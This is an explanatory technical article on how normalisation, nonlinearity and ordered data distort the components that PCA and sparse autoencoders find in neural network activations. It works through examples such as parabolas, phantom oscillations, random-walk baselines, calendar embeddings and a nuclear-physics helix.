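# How normalisation and nonlinearity distort the components found in neural network activations

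## What linear decompositions assume about activations

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it. A network processes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the input. (In a language model, each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of one.) An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. In current language models $d$ is in the thousands, which is too many numbers to interpret by reading them. Researchers instead write each activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions and then try to identify what each direction represents. For example, one direction's weight might grow in French text, and another's just before the model refuses a request.

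The two usual methods for decomposing activations linearly are principal component analysis (PCA) and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. Both return directions for any data, even data with no concepts in it. Some of these directions therefore come from the data's curvature, its scale, a constant offset or a normalisation step, and are easy to mistake for concepts.

### From layers to directions

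Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

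Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. The stream is therefore a sum of outputs from parts of the network. Interpretability researchers hope to write it as a sum of concepts, which requires a further hypothesis.

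Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every concept, and a weak version, which covers some. The idea owes much to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by 2023 and 612 by December 2025. A substantial fraction of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

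The strong version is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues cite days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which lie on a spiral, and no single direction captures either. Even the favourable cases depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified discs as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99%. The weak version has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear directions from next-token training, but Lee and colleagues point out that the derivation covers only the last layer before the output, and researchers mostly train SAEs on the middle layers.

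Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that the linear representation hypothesis combines: that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, and that a linear readout can recover the weights. PCA and SAEs assume something like both, but they also depend on lengths and angles, which neither claim defines. Much of the trouble with components starts with this dependence. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that none of the common formulations of the hypothesis requires lengths or angles, although the usual evidence for it does.

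### Principal component analysis

Take $n$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, subtract their mean $\bar h$ and form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

The variance of the data along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top C u$. The first principal component, PC1, is the unit vector that maximises this variance. PC2 maximises it among unit vectors orthogonal to PC1, and each later component does so among those orthogonal to all earlier ones. These vectors are eigenvectors of $C$, so $C u_j = \lambda_j u_j$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $u_j$, so component $j$ accounts for a share $\lambda_j / \sum_k \lambda_k$ of the total. The coordinates of the data along different components are uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent.

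PCA's output depends only on the mean of the data and $C$, so very different datasets can give the same result. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three sets of points with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur drawn as one line. The components capture all the structure in the Gaussian cloud, but they indicate two dimensions of variation in the dinosaur, even though its points lie along a one-dimensional curve.

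PCA's components must be at right angles to each other, but concepts overlap and correlate. If two concept directions are 60 degrees apart, PCA cannot return both. It also cannot return more than $d$ components from $d$-dimensional activations, although many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). Barez and colleagues add that much of the interesting information depends on the region or context an activation comes from, which global variance does not capture. They cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most baselines, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. However, PCA beat SAEs in some tests of where a network holds a given variable.

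Analyses of activations often treat variance as a measure of importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a counterexample from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). A small network learned to classify strings of binary digits by two independent properties, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It got both right on held-out data, and its last layer used both in the same way, to give a yes-or-no answer. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The top components separated the data by the easy property but showed no clear trace of the hard one, so an analysis that kept only those components would have missed one of the two classifications the network had learned.

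Part of the gap comes from learning order, since training the hard property first narrows it. Another part arises because a network can encode a nonlinear property in several ways that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads the property's variance over more dimensions. The gap misleads people who interpret the components, although Lampinen and colleagues grant that one may hesitate to call it a bias because it reflects a real difference between the two computations.

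### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE drops the right angles and the limit of $d$ components. Its encoder computes a long list of mostly zero numbers from the activation, and its decoder adds up one direction for each number that is not zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a latent. There are more latents than dimensions; Barez and colleagues say the standard choice for the middle of the residual stream is four to eight times as many. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat h$ and $h$, subject to a rule that keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Three such rules are common.

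The oldest way to make the latents sparse is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the squared error. Because this penalty grows with the size of each latent as well as the number that are nonzero, it makes the latents systematically too small. An SAE could also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the decoder's columns, so people usually fix those columns at length one. TopK doesn't use the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ typically between 32 and 150. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

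PCA ranks directions by variance, and SAE training trades squared reconstruction error against the number (or size) of active latents. Neither criterion measures whether a component corresponds to a concept. Many latents in language models turn out to have recognisable meanings, which is a striking empirical finding, but the objective does not guarantee it. Variance also affects SAE training, because reconstructing only the average along a direction adds exactly the variance along that direction to the mean squared error. Leaving out a direction with a hundred times the variance therefore adds a hundred times as much error, whatever the direction means.

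Theorems showing that dictionary learning recovers the true directions assume that activations are sparse sums of those directions and that the directions are close to orthogonal. Barez and colleagues think that substantial overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models. They also report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, and that the frequent and semantically clear latents are the most stable. Finding a latent with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network contains it as a unit, though this instability doesn't show that any particular latent is spurious.

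### Normalisation by the network and by the analyst

The word "normalisation" covers two operations that have nothing to do with each other except the arithmetic. Inside a transformer, layers called LayerNorm or RMSNorm rescale each activation to a fixed length before the next component reads it. They are part of the function the network computes, and taking them out would change its answers. An analyst, on the other hand, copies activations out of the network and adjusts the copies before decomposing them. The network never runs on those. The usual adjustments are:

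- Mean-centring subtracts the dataset's average activation from every activation.
- Per-token scaling divides each activation by its own length, so that only its direction remains.
- Standardising divides each dimension, usually after centring, by its standard deviation across the dataset.
- Whitening applies a linear map after which every direction has the same variance and no two dimensions correlate.

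Yao and colleagues worked out which common measurements survive which changes of coordinates. The span of the centred activations survives any invertible linear map. The leading principal subspace survives shifts, rotations and a uniform change of scale, but standardising and whitening stretch some directions more than others, and the order of variances goes with them. (After whitening, PCA has no order left to find.)

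SAEs are even more sensitive to linear transformations of the activations. If a map $A$ transforms the activations, adjusting the encoder and decoder can keep every latent at its old value, but the reconstruction error changes from $h - \hat h$ to $A(h - \hat h)$. The squared length of every possible error stays the same only if $A$ is a rotation or a reflection. Any other map changes the training objective, so the SAE may well learn different latents.

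The network does not necessarily determine how an analyst should measure distances between activations. For the final representations, *On the Origins of Linear Representations* notes that the standard training objective does not single out the Euclidean inner product, and finds it surprising that Euclidean geometry encodes meaning as well as it does. In the residual stream, standardising also depends on the choice of coordinate axes, because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. On the standard account, which Barez and colleagues follow, no operation there singles out these axes, so they may have no special role in the network.

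### One curve, two components

A two-dimensional example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a network represents a single quantity $x$, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, as the activation $(x, x^2)$, which lies on a parabola. The value of $x$ determines both coordinates.

The average of $x$ is 0 and the average of $x^2$ is 1/3. The variance along the first axis is therefore 1/3, and along the second it is

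$$E[x^4] - \left(E[x^2]\right)^2 = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{45}$$

The covariance between the axes is $E[x^3] = 0$, because the left and right halves of the curve cancel. The two axes are therefore the principal components, and the second has variance 4/45 out of a total of 19/45, or 21%. This second component reflects the bend in the curve, but because its share of the variance is sizeable and it is uncorrelated with the first, someone is likely to mistake it for a separate factor and give it a name such as "intensity".

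Multiplying the second axis by 3 raises its variance ninefold, to 4/5, and the bend becomes PC1 with about 71% of the variance. The two components swap order at a factor of $\sqrt{15}/2$, roughly 1.94, which is the relative factor that standardising applies. After standardising, both variances are 1 and the covariance is still 0, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector and PCA no longer determines the components.

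Unfortunately, software will not report this. In any finite sample, the correlation $r$ between the two axes differs slightly from zero, and a matrix with ones on the diagonal and $r$ off it has its eigenvectors at 45 degrees however small $r$ is. The analyst gets two clean-looking components, each an equal mixture of position and bend, and their order depends on the sign of the sampling error.

Other routine choices shift the result too:

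| Treatment of the data | Spread along first axis | Spread along second axis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 1/3 | 4/45 | Bend is PC2, 21% |
| No centring (mean squares in place of variances) | 1/3 | 1/5 | Second axis comes second, 37.5% |
| Triple the second axis, centre | 1/3 | 4/5 | Bend is PC1, 71% |
| Scale each point to length 1, centre | 0.785 | 0.043 | Second axis comes second, 5% |
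| Standardise | 1 | 1 | Components undetermined |
| Keep only $x$ between 0 and 1, centre | 1/12 | 4/45 | Tilted components, 98.4% and 1.6% |

Without centring, more than half of the second axis's figure comes from the parabola's offset from the origin. Scaling every point to length 1 splits the curve at $x = 0$, because neighbouring points on either side of the origin move to opposite sides of the unit circle. The last row uses unscaled data with no negative values of $x$, which leaves only half of the parabola, so the curve is nearly straight.

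The second axis may still matter to the network, because a bend can be useful. A threshold on $x^2$ separates the ends of the range from the middle in one step, which no threshold on $x$ alone can do, so curving the line can help a network that has to make that distinction. We cannot determine from the variance shares whether any later layer uses the bend.

### Three verdicts, three tests

Only some suspicious components are pure artefacts. The method, the preprocessing or a generic property of the data produces these, and they would appear even in data without the supposed variable. The 45-degree components of the standardised parabola are an example. Other suspicious components track a real property of the network's activations that does not correspond to a concept in the text. Vector length is the standard example, since a handful of extremely long activations can determine PC1 by themselves.

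The concept may also be real, but the method has split it or merged it with something else. With the centred parabola, the method reports one quantity as two. The circle of weekdays is also split, since it needs two components, neither of which is a day. SAEs can split concepts too. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has absorbed part of the S direction. PCA merges two correlated concepts when it has to fit them to perpendicular axes.

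One way to decide between these verdicts is to run the same analysis on a null model, meaning data that share the generic properties of the activations but lack the variable in question. For example, Park and colleagues found that concepts that can vary independently, such as grammatical gender and language, have orthogonal directions under a specially chosen inner product. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and co-workers weakened this claim by pointing out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening can make them so. The original observation stands, but it no longer distinguishes concepts from noise. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of null. A Gaussian cloud with variances 1/3 and 4/45 reproduces the parabola's components exactly, so the 21% is not evidence of a curve, although a plot of the parabola's points would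 still reveal one.

Changing the preprocessing is an easier check, and the table above gives an example. If a component's share of the variance goes from 5% to 71% under defensible treatments, its rank isn't worth reporting. But a component that disappears may still be real. Per-token scaling, for example, removes the length of each activation vector by design, and whether that length matters depends on the network.

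The remaining test is intervention, which means deleting the component from the activations, or adding more of it, while the network runs and watching the output. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern as a representation when one can reliably decode the information from it and when changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. The change must be the expected one because deleting a direction may degrade every kind of output alike, which shows that the network depends on the direction but doesn't tie it to a particular concept. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for specificity as well as necessity and sufficiency.

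In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) added fixed vectors to the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open language model, to steer it towards target behaviours across 36 sets of binary-choice questions. The vectors worked better where examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector, and where the individual differences between such examples pointed in the same direction. Braun's explanation is that a single direction often approximates the underlying representation badly. If so, a failed intervention may mean that the concept lies along a curve that a straight line doesn't follow.

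## Waves in the principal components of ordered data

PCA turned one quantity into two components for the parabola $(x, x^2)$, and it can turn one quantity into dozens when data have a natural order. Months, years, positions in a text and training steps all have an order, and activations tend to change gradually along it. A plot of each activation's PC1 coordinate against its place in the order usually shows a slow wave. PC2 gives a faster wave and PC3 a faster one still, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Neuroscientists call these waves phantom oscillations.

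### Why PCA returns waves

Suppose $n$ activations $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ form a ring, one for each month for example, and the inner product of any two depends only on how many steps apart they are:

$$x_s^\top x_t = c(t-s)$$

The function $c$ is symmetric, and steps wrap around the ring, so December and January are one step apart. Let $G$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of these inner products. After centring, $G$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a factor of $n$. Each eigenvector of $G$ gives the coordinates of the $n$ points along one principal component, up to scale, so any wave in an eigenvector appears in the analyst's plot.

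Each row of $G$ is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes $G$ a circulant matrix. Now multiply $G$ by a wave that completes $k$ whole cycles around the ring, $v_t = e^{2\pi i k t/n}$, and write $r$ for $t-s$:

$$(Gv)_s = \sum_t c(t-s)\, e^{2\pi i k t/n} = e^{2\pi i k s/n} \sum_r c(r)\, e^{2\pi i k r/n} = \lambda_k v_s$$

The sum over $r$ doesn't depend on $s$, because a ring looks the same from every starting point. So the wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the discrete Fourier transform of $c$. Since $c$ is symmetric, the waves for $k$ and $-k$ have the same eigenvalue and combine into a cosine and a sine. The wave with $k=0$ is constant, and centring removes it.

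Only the eigenvalues depend on $c$, so the waves are the same for every such ring of $n$ points, whatever the activations represent. When similarity falls off gradually with distance, the slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so PCA lists them first.

PCA can produce sinusoids from data that contain none. Suppose twelve perpendicular axes are arranged in a ring, and each of twelve activations has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ on two neighbouring axes and zero on the other ten. Neighbouring activations share one axis, so $c(0)=1$, $c(\pm 1)=1/2$, and all other inner products are zero. The eigenvalues are $1+\cos(2\pi k/12)$. PC1 and PC2 then arrange the twelve points in a circle and account for 37% of the variance. The next two components, which complete two cycles around the ring, account for 30%. The order around the ring is a real property of these data, but the cosines come from PCA. PCA also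 doesn't determine which point is at the top of the circle, because the cosine and sine components have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of the pair is equally valid.

*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) gives a version of this result for physical systems on a grid. It relates the principal components of translation-invariant systems to the grid's reciprocal lattice vectors, which label its plane waves, and the eigenvalues to the discrete Fourier transform of the sampled configurations.

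### Arches, shifts and brain recordings

Most sequences have two ends. Their matrix of inner products isn't circulant, but for gradually changing data the eigenvectors usually stay close to waves. In the simplest case the coordinate along component $k$ is a series of half-waves, $\cos(k\theta)$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 at one end of the sequence to $\pi$ at the other. PC1 then falls steadily from end to end, and PC2 falls and rises again. Because

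$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$$

a plot of PC2 against PC1 is a parabola, the familiar arch. PC3 against PC1 is an S-shaped cubic. Plots of one sinusoid against another are called Lissajous curves, and the arch is the simplest of this family.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) raised the problem for brain recordings. As Dyer and Kording recount it, Shinn ran PCA on signals that were smooth in time or space, and on brief signals that had shifted relative to one another. Both gave oscillating components. Smoothness works as in the examples above. The effect of shifts follows from a short calculation. Suppose every trial of an experiment contains the same single bump $s(t)$, but with a small random delay $\varepsilon$. Then

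$$s(t-\varepsilon) \approx s(t) - \varepsilon\, s'(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 s''(t)$$

After centring removes the average, most of the remaining variation lies along $s'(t)$, which has one positive and one negative lobe. The next component lies roughly along $s''(t)$, which has three lobes. Each trial contains a single bump and the trials differ only in its delay, but the components look like bursts of oscillation at increasing frequencies.

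Methods more elaborate than PCA can also produce spurious patterns. Dyer and Kording cite work showing that jPCA, a method related to PCA and designed to detect rotating activity, can find rotations that don't exist.

### Random walks as a null model

A random walk is a useful comparison for ordered data because its steps follow no pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out its principal components in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. If a walk starts at the origin and takes $n$ steps of length one in random directions, in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions, the steps are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of the positions $x_s$ and $x_t$, reached after $s$ and $t$ steps, is therefore about $\min(s,t)$, the number of steps they have in common.

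Centring this matrix of inner products gives one with a simple inverse (on sequences that average to zero). The inverse compares each entry with its neighbours: it turns $v_t$ into $2v_t - v_{t-1} - v_{t+1}$, and at the two ends it subtracts the single neighbour from $v_t$. Applied to the half-waves $v_t = \cos(\pi k (t-\tfrac{1}{2})/n)$, it multiplies them by $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)$. The half-waves are therefore the eigenvectors of the centred matrix too, with the reciprocal eigenvalues:

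$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The approximation holds when $k$ is small compared with $n$. Since $\sum_k 1/k^2 = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ of a long walk has a share of the variance equal to

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

That gives 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance for the first three components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein have the same formula, but they put the first two components together at about 80%, when the formula gives 76%. Their figures of 95% for twelve components and 99% for 66 are right. In an intermediate step, they divide by the total for the uncentred walk, which would make the shares add up to one third, and then rescale them to sum to 1. The other two thirds comes from the walk's average position, which centring removes. Without centring, the first three shares would be 81%, 9% and 3%.

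A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed the predicted curves almost exactly. The prediction also holds when the steps are non-Gaussian or larger in some directions than others, as long as their variation spreads over many more directions than there are steps. A constant drift dominates PC1, and the later components look like those of a walk without drift. A pull back towards a centre flattens the spectrum once the walk has gone far enough for the pull to affect it.

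The comparison was aimed at a popular way of picturing training, in which researchers record all of a network's weights at successive steps, run PCA on the recordings and plot the path. Earlier work had noted that two components hold most of the variance. This doesn't show that training is simple, because the same is true of a random walk in a space of any high dimension. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions before running PCA. In the middle of training, the paths looked almost identical to a random walk's, except that PC1 held more variance than it would for a random walk. They took the excess as a sign that the network moves in a consistent direction over long stretches. We can therefore learn something about training from how the path differs from a random walk's,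 but very little from the arch.

The null model can also include known properties of the data. In a linear regression on synthetic data, the size of the training steps shrank exponentially. A random walk whose steps shrank in the same way gave very similar curves, so the shrinking steps were enough to explain the distorted arches.

A turning point in one of these curves does not by itself show that training entered a new stage, because a plain random walk also produces them. Its PC2 turns halfway through, and its PC3 turns at one third and two thirds. Any stretch of a random walk is another random walk, so if the analyst keeps only the first half of the recording, the turn in PC2 moves to the middle of that half. A turn that stays at the same training step when the window changes is much better evidence of a real transition.

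The same check applies inside a transformer, because the residual stream is a running sum. If successive layers added vectors of similar length in unrelated directions, PCA on one token's activations across the layers would produce an arch that turns halfway through the network, regardless of what the middle layers compute.

### Months and years in word embeddings

So far the waves have mostly been a nuisance. But language models do seem to arrange months in a circle and years along a curve, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from text. They start with word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur close together, the relevant quantity is

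$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

$M$ is zero for words that occur independently and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Models like word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate $M$. Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that $M$ for two months depends only on the interval between them. The matrix for the months is then circulant, so the Fourier argument applies.

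In English Wikipedia the assumption holds well for both months and years. $M$ falls off roughly exponentially, as $e^{-|\Delta|/\sigma}$, where $\Delta$ is the interval on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 over the whole range. (For months, one adds up the contributions from repeated years, and for years one first shifts $M$ by a constant.) The predicted amplitude of the $n$th wave is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

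For months, the wavenumbers are $k_n = \pi n$, and each amplitude applies to both a sine and a cosine. The series of years has ends, so its wavenumbers instead solve $\tan k = -\sigma k$ for odd $n$ and $\tan k = k/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$ for even $n$.

To get a feel for the numbers, take $\sigma = 1$, so that the exponential drops to 37% of its starting value over half the range:

| Sequence | First three wavenumbers | Amplitudes | Shares of variance |
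|---|---|---|---|
| Months (sine and cosine pairs) | 3.14, 6.28, 9.42 | 0.429, 0.222, 0.149 | 59%, 16%, 7% |
| Years | 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 | 0.625, 0.412, 0.282 | 45%, 20%, 9% |
| Random walk | 1.57, 3.14, 4.71 | in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 | 61%, 15%, 7% |

The amplitudes hold for many closely spaced points. With only twelve months, they are 0.434, 0.233 and 0.166. At this width, the variance shares of the calendar pairs nearly match those of a random walk's single components, because the variance under an exponential kernel also falls as $1/k^2$ once $\sigma k$ is large. A list of variance shares therefore can't distinguish a calendar from a random walk.

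The row for years also shows how an arch becomes a horseshoe. With a wavenumber of 2.03, PC1 completes more than a half-wave over the range, so it turns back before the ends. For the years 1700 to 2020 and $\sigma=1$, it would peak around 1984 and then decline, so anyone who read PC1 as a measure of how recent a year is would put 2020 before 1984.

Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. In both, months formed a closed loop and years formed an open curve. For the word embeddings, plots of one component against another followed the predicted Lissajous curves. The theory correctly predicts the wavenumbers and relative amplitudes, but usually not the absolute scale, because the actual $M$ has many negative eigenvalues and the inner products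 of the embeddings reflect only the eigenvalues' absolute values.

Some of the failures are informative. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that those years are no longer interchangeable with others. "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, "May" returns to the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. When they mapped US states, Gemma's first component separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. They omitted that component as a product of tokenisation, even though it had the largest variance.

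Karkada and colleagues also tested where the circle comes from. Although they describe the experiment as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, they edited the table of co-occurrences directly, setting each pair of months to the value it would have if the months were independent. This makes $M$ zero for all 144 month–month entries. Surprisingly, in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions the months still lay in a circle and in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original co-occurrences that the experiment had erased.

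This happens because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, so changing 144 entries in a table of 625 million barely affects them. Adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. This is good evidence that time of year is a real variable in the statistics of English, and that the embeddings pick it up from the whole vocabulary.

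### Forced by PCA or stored by the network

Waves in the principal components don't prove that a network represents time of year as a set of sinusoids, because the ring of twelve overlapping axes also gave cosines, and its activations were purely local. The dispute is whether the waves only result from running PCA on ordered data or are also the form in which the network stores and uses the order.

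There are decent arguments that networks can use these waves in computation. If the inner products between activations depend only on distance around the ring, then one fixed linear map, which preserves lengths and angles, carries every activation to the next. For the months of the year, this map rotates the plane of PC1 and PC2 by 30 degrees, so a network could find the next month with a single rotation. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use Fourier structure in modular addition, and that they use a similar curve to count the characters in a line of text.

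PC1 alone places a year only roughly, and each later component, with its faster wave, sharpens the estimate. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points on a ring, the squared error of the best linear readout falls at least about as fast as one over the number of components. Embeddings of years followed the same trend. A component that completes three cycles between 1700 and 2020 may help a network locate a year, although it corresponds to no three-cycle process in history.

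But the rotation doesn't show whether the model uses the cosines or the local axes. For the ring of overlapping axes, the map from each activation to the next moves every axis along by one place, and this same linear map looks like a rotation in the plane of PC1 and PC2. The cosines and the local axes both describe the twelve points exactly, and PCA always returns the cosines. To choose between them, one has to test what later layers read from the activations, by deleting or rotating a particular pair of components and checking whether the model's answers move by the predicted number of months.

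So in most cases it seems right to treat the curve as the finding and the individual waves as coordinates on it. PC3 of the calendar, like the bend in the parabola, is not a separate concept.

### A helix in a nuclear physics network

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own learned embedding. In the first three principal components, the embeddings formed a helix in numerical order. Because this pattern could be a phantom oscillation, the researchers explicitly asked whether those components were meaningful.

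One of their two reasons for thinking so was that the network still predicted well when they kept only the leading components of its embeddings or activations and set the rest to zero. This shows the leading components carry the information, but it doesn't rule out phantom waves. If the embeddings lie on any smooth curve, its slowest waves hold most of the variance, and a network that uses the curve will probably do well with those alone.

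Their other reason was that the components had more structure than noise would produce, and the evidence for this is stronger. One of the top three components separated even proton numbers from odd ones. Alternation between even and odd is the highest-frequency wave a sequence of integers can have, so PCA on smoothly varying data would rank it last. The properties of nuclei depend on whether their protons and neutrons pair up, and networks with a clearer split predicted held-out nuclei better. The helix also differs from the random-walk pattern because it needs two components with the same frequency plus a steady trend, whereas each component of a random walk has its own frequency.

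In further experiments, the helix appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. Networks trained on other properties often put the numbers partly in order but didn't form a helix. So the same integers and the same PCA aren't enough to produce one.

Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a helix to the embeddings, changed its shape and ran the network on the result. Stretching the helix by 20% raised the predicted energies by a roughly constant amount per particle, much like the largest term in the physicists' standard formula. A larger radius sharpened the arcs in the predictions, and doubling the frequency produced two arcs where there had been one. An intervention should cause specific, predictable changes like these. But the fits used the part of the embeddings that looked most like a helix, and the cleanest results came from a network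 trained on the formula's output instead of measured data. Kitouni and colleagues also didn't report a random-walk baseline, which would have shown how often PCA produces something that looks like a helix.

The training penalty also affects the shape of the embeddings. Kitouni and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights and, they believe, favours curves that wind around the origin. A network trained without it had somewhat comparable accuracy on held-out nuclei, but its embeddings lay along a continuous curve that was not a helix. Networks that have a helix do use it to predict binding energy, but the prediction doesn't require one.

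## Sparse dictionaries fitted to curved representations

PCA describes a curve with waves that each run along its whole length. An SAE fitted to the same curve usually has latents that each fire on one stretch of it, which researchers call tiling. For example, if a language model tracks how many characters into a line of text it is, an SAE may have one latent for characters 35 to 55 and another for 45 to 65. Someone who reads these latents one at a time is likely to mistake them for separate concepts, although the network is tracking a single count.

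### Covering a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a very simple curve, a circle of radius one in a plane. The SAEs had an L1 penalty and a ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero. Four latents can rebuild every point exactly, two pointing in opposite directions along the horizontal axis and two along the vertical. But the total loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs got more latents, and levelled off only once they had dozens. In the SAE with 24 latents, each latent fired only on a short arc.

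The gain can come entirely from the sparsity penalty. Suppose $n$ decoder directions of length one are evenly spaced around the circle, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the nearest two. Averaged over the circle, the latents then sum to

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

Reconstructing a point on the unit circle exactly takes coefficients that sum to an average of 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The sum can't fall below 1, because a weighted sum of unit vectors can't be longer than the sum of its weights. With an ideal encoder, 24 latents would reconstruct the circle no better than four, and their only advantage would be a 21% smaller penalty on the coefficients.

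As with PCA, any rotation of the directions around the circle is equally good, so two training runs can learn different latents from the same data.

### Common curves and rare concepts

Latents that an SAE spends on a curve aren't available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. If concept $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of activations, and $n_i$ latents reduce the loss on it to $L_i(n_i)$, then training should minimise

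$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent helps represent only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues accept that this is false of real SAEs.

A concept that is simply present or absent needs one latent. If all concepts were like that, an SAE with $N$ latents would find the $N$ most common ones. A curve can keep absorbing latents, with a loss that falls as $n^{-\beta}$. Suppose the most common concept is such a curve, all the others are present-or-absent, and frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. One more latent on the curve then saves $p_1 \beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a first latent for concept $j$ saves $p_1 j^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum these are equal, so

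$$j^{1+\alpha} = \frac{n^{1+\beta}}{\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ and 100 million latents, the SAE learns about 2.9 million concepts and uses the other 97 million latents on the curve. Michaud and colleagues simulated this case with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, and got 3 million concepts. More generally, they show that when every concept is a curve and $\beta < \alpha$, the share of latents that learn a new concept tends to zero as the SAE grows.

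Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this regime. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions did have a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional shape, two per axis, one in each direction. Real concepts probably vary in intensity too, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against real SAEs being in this regime.

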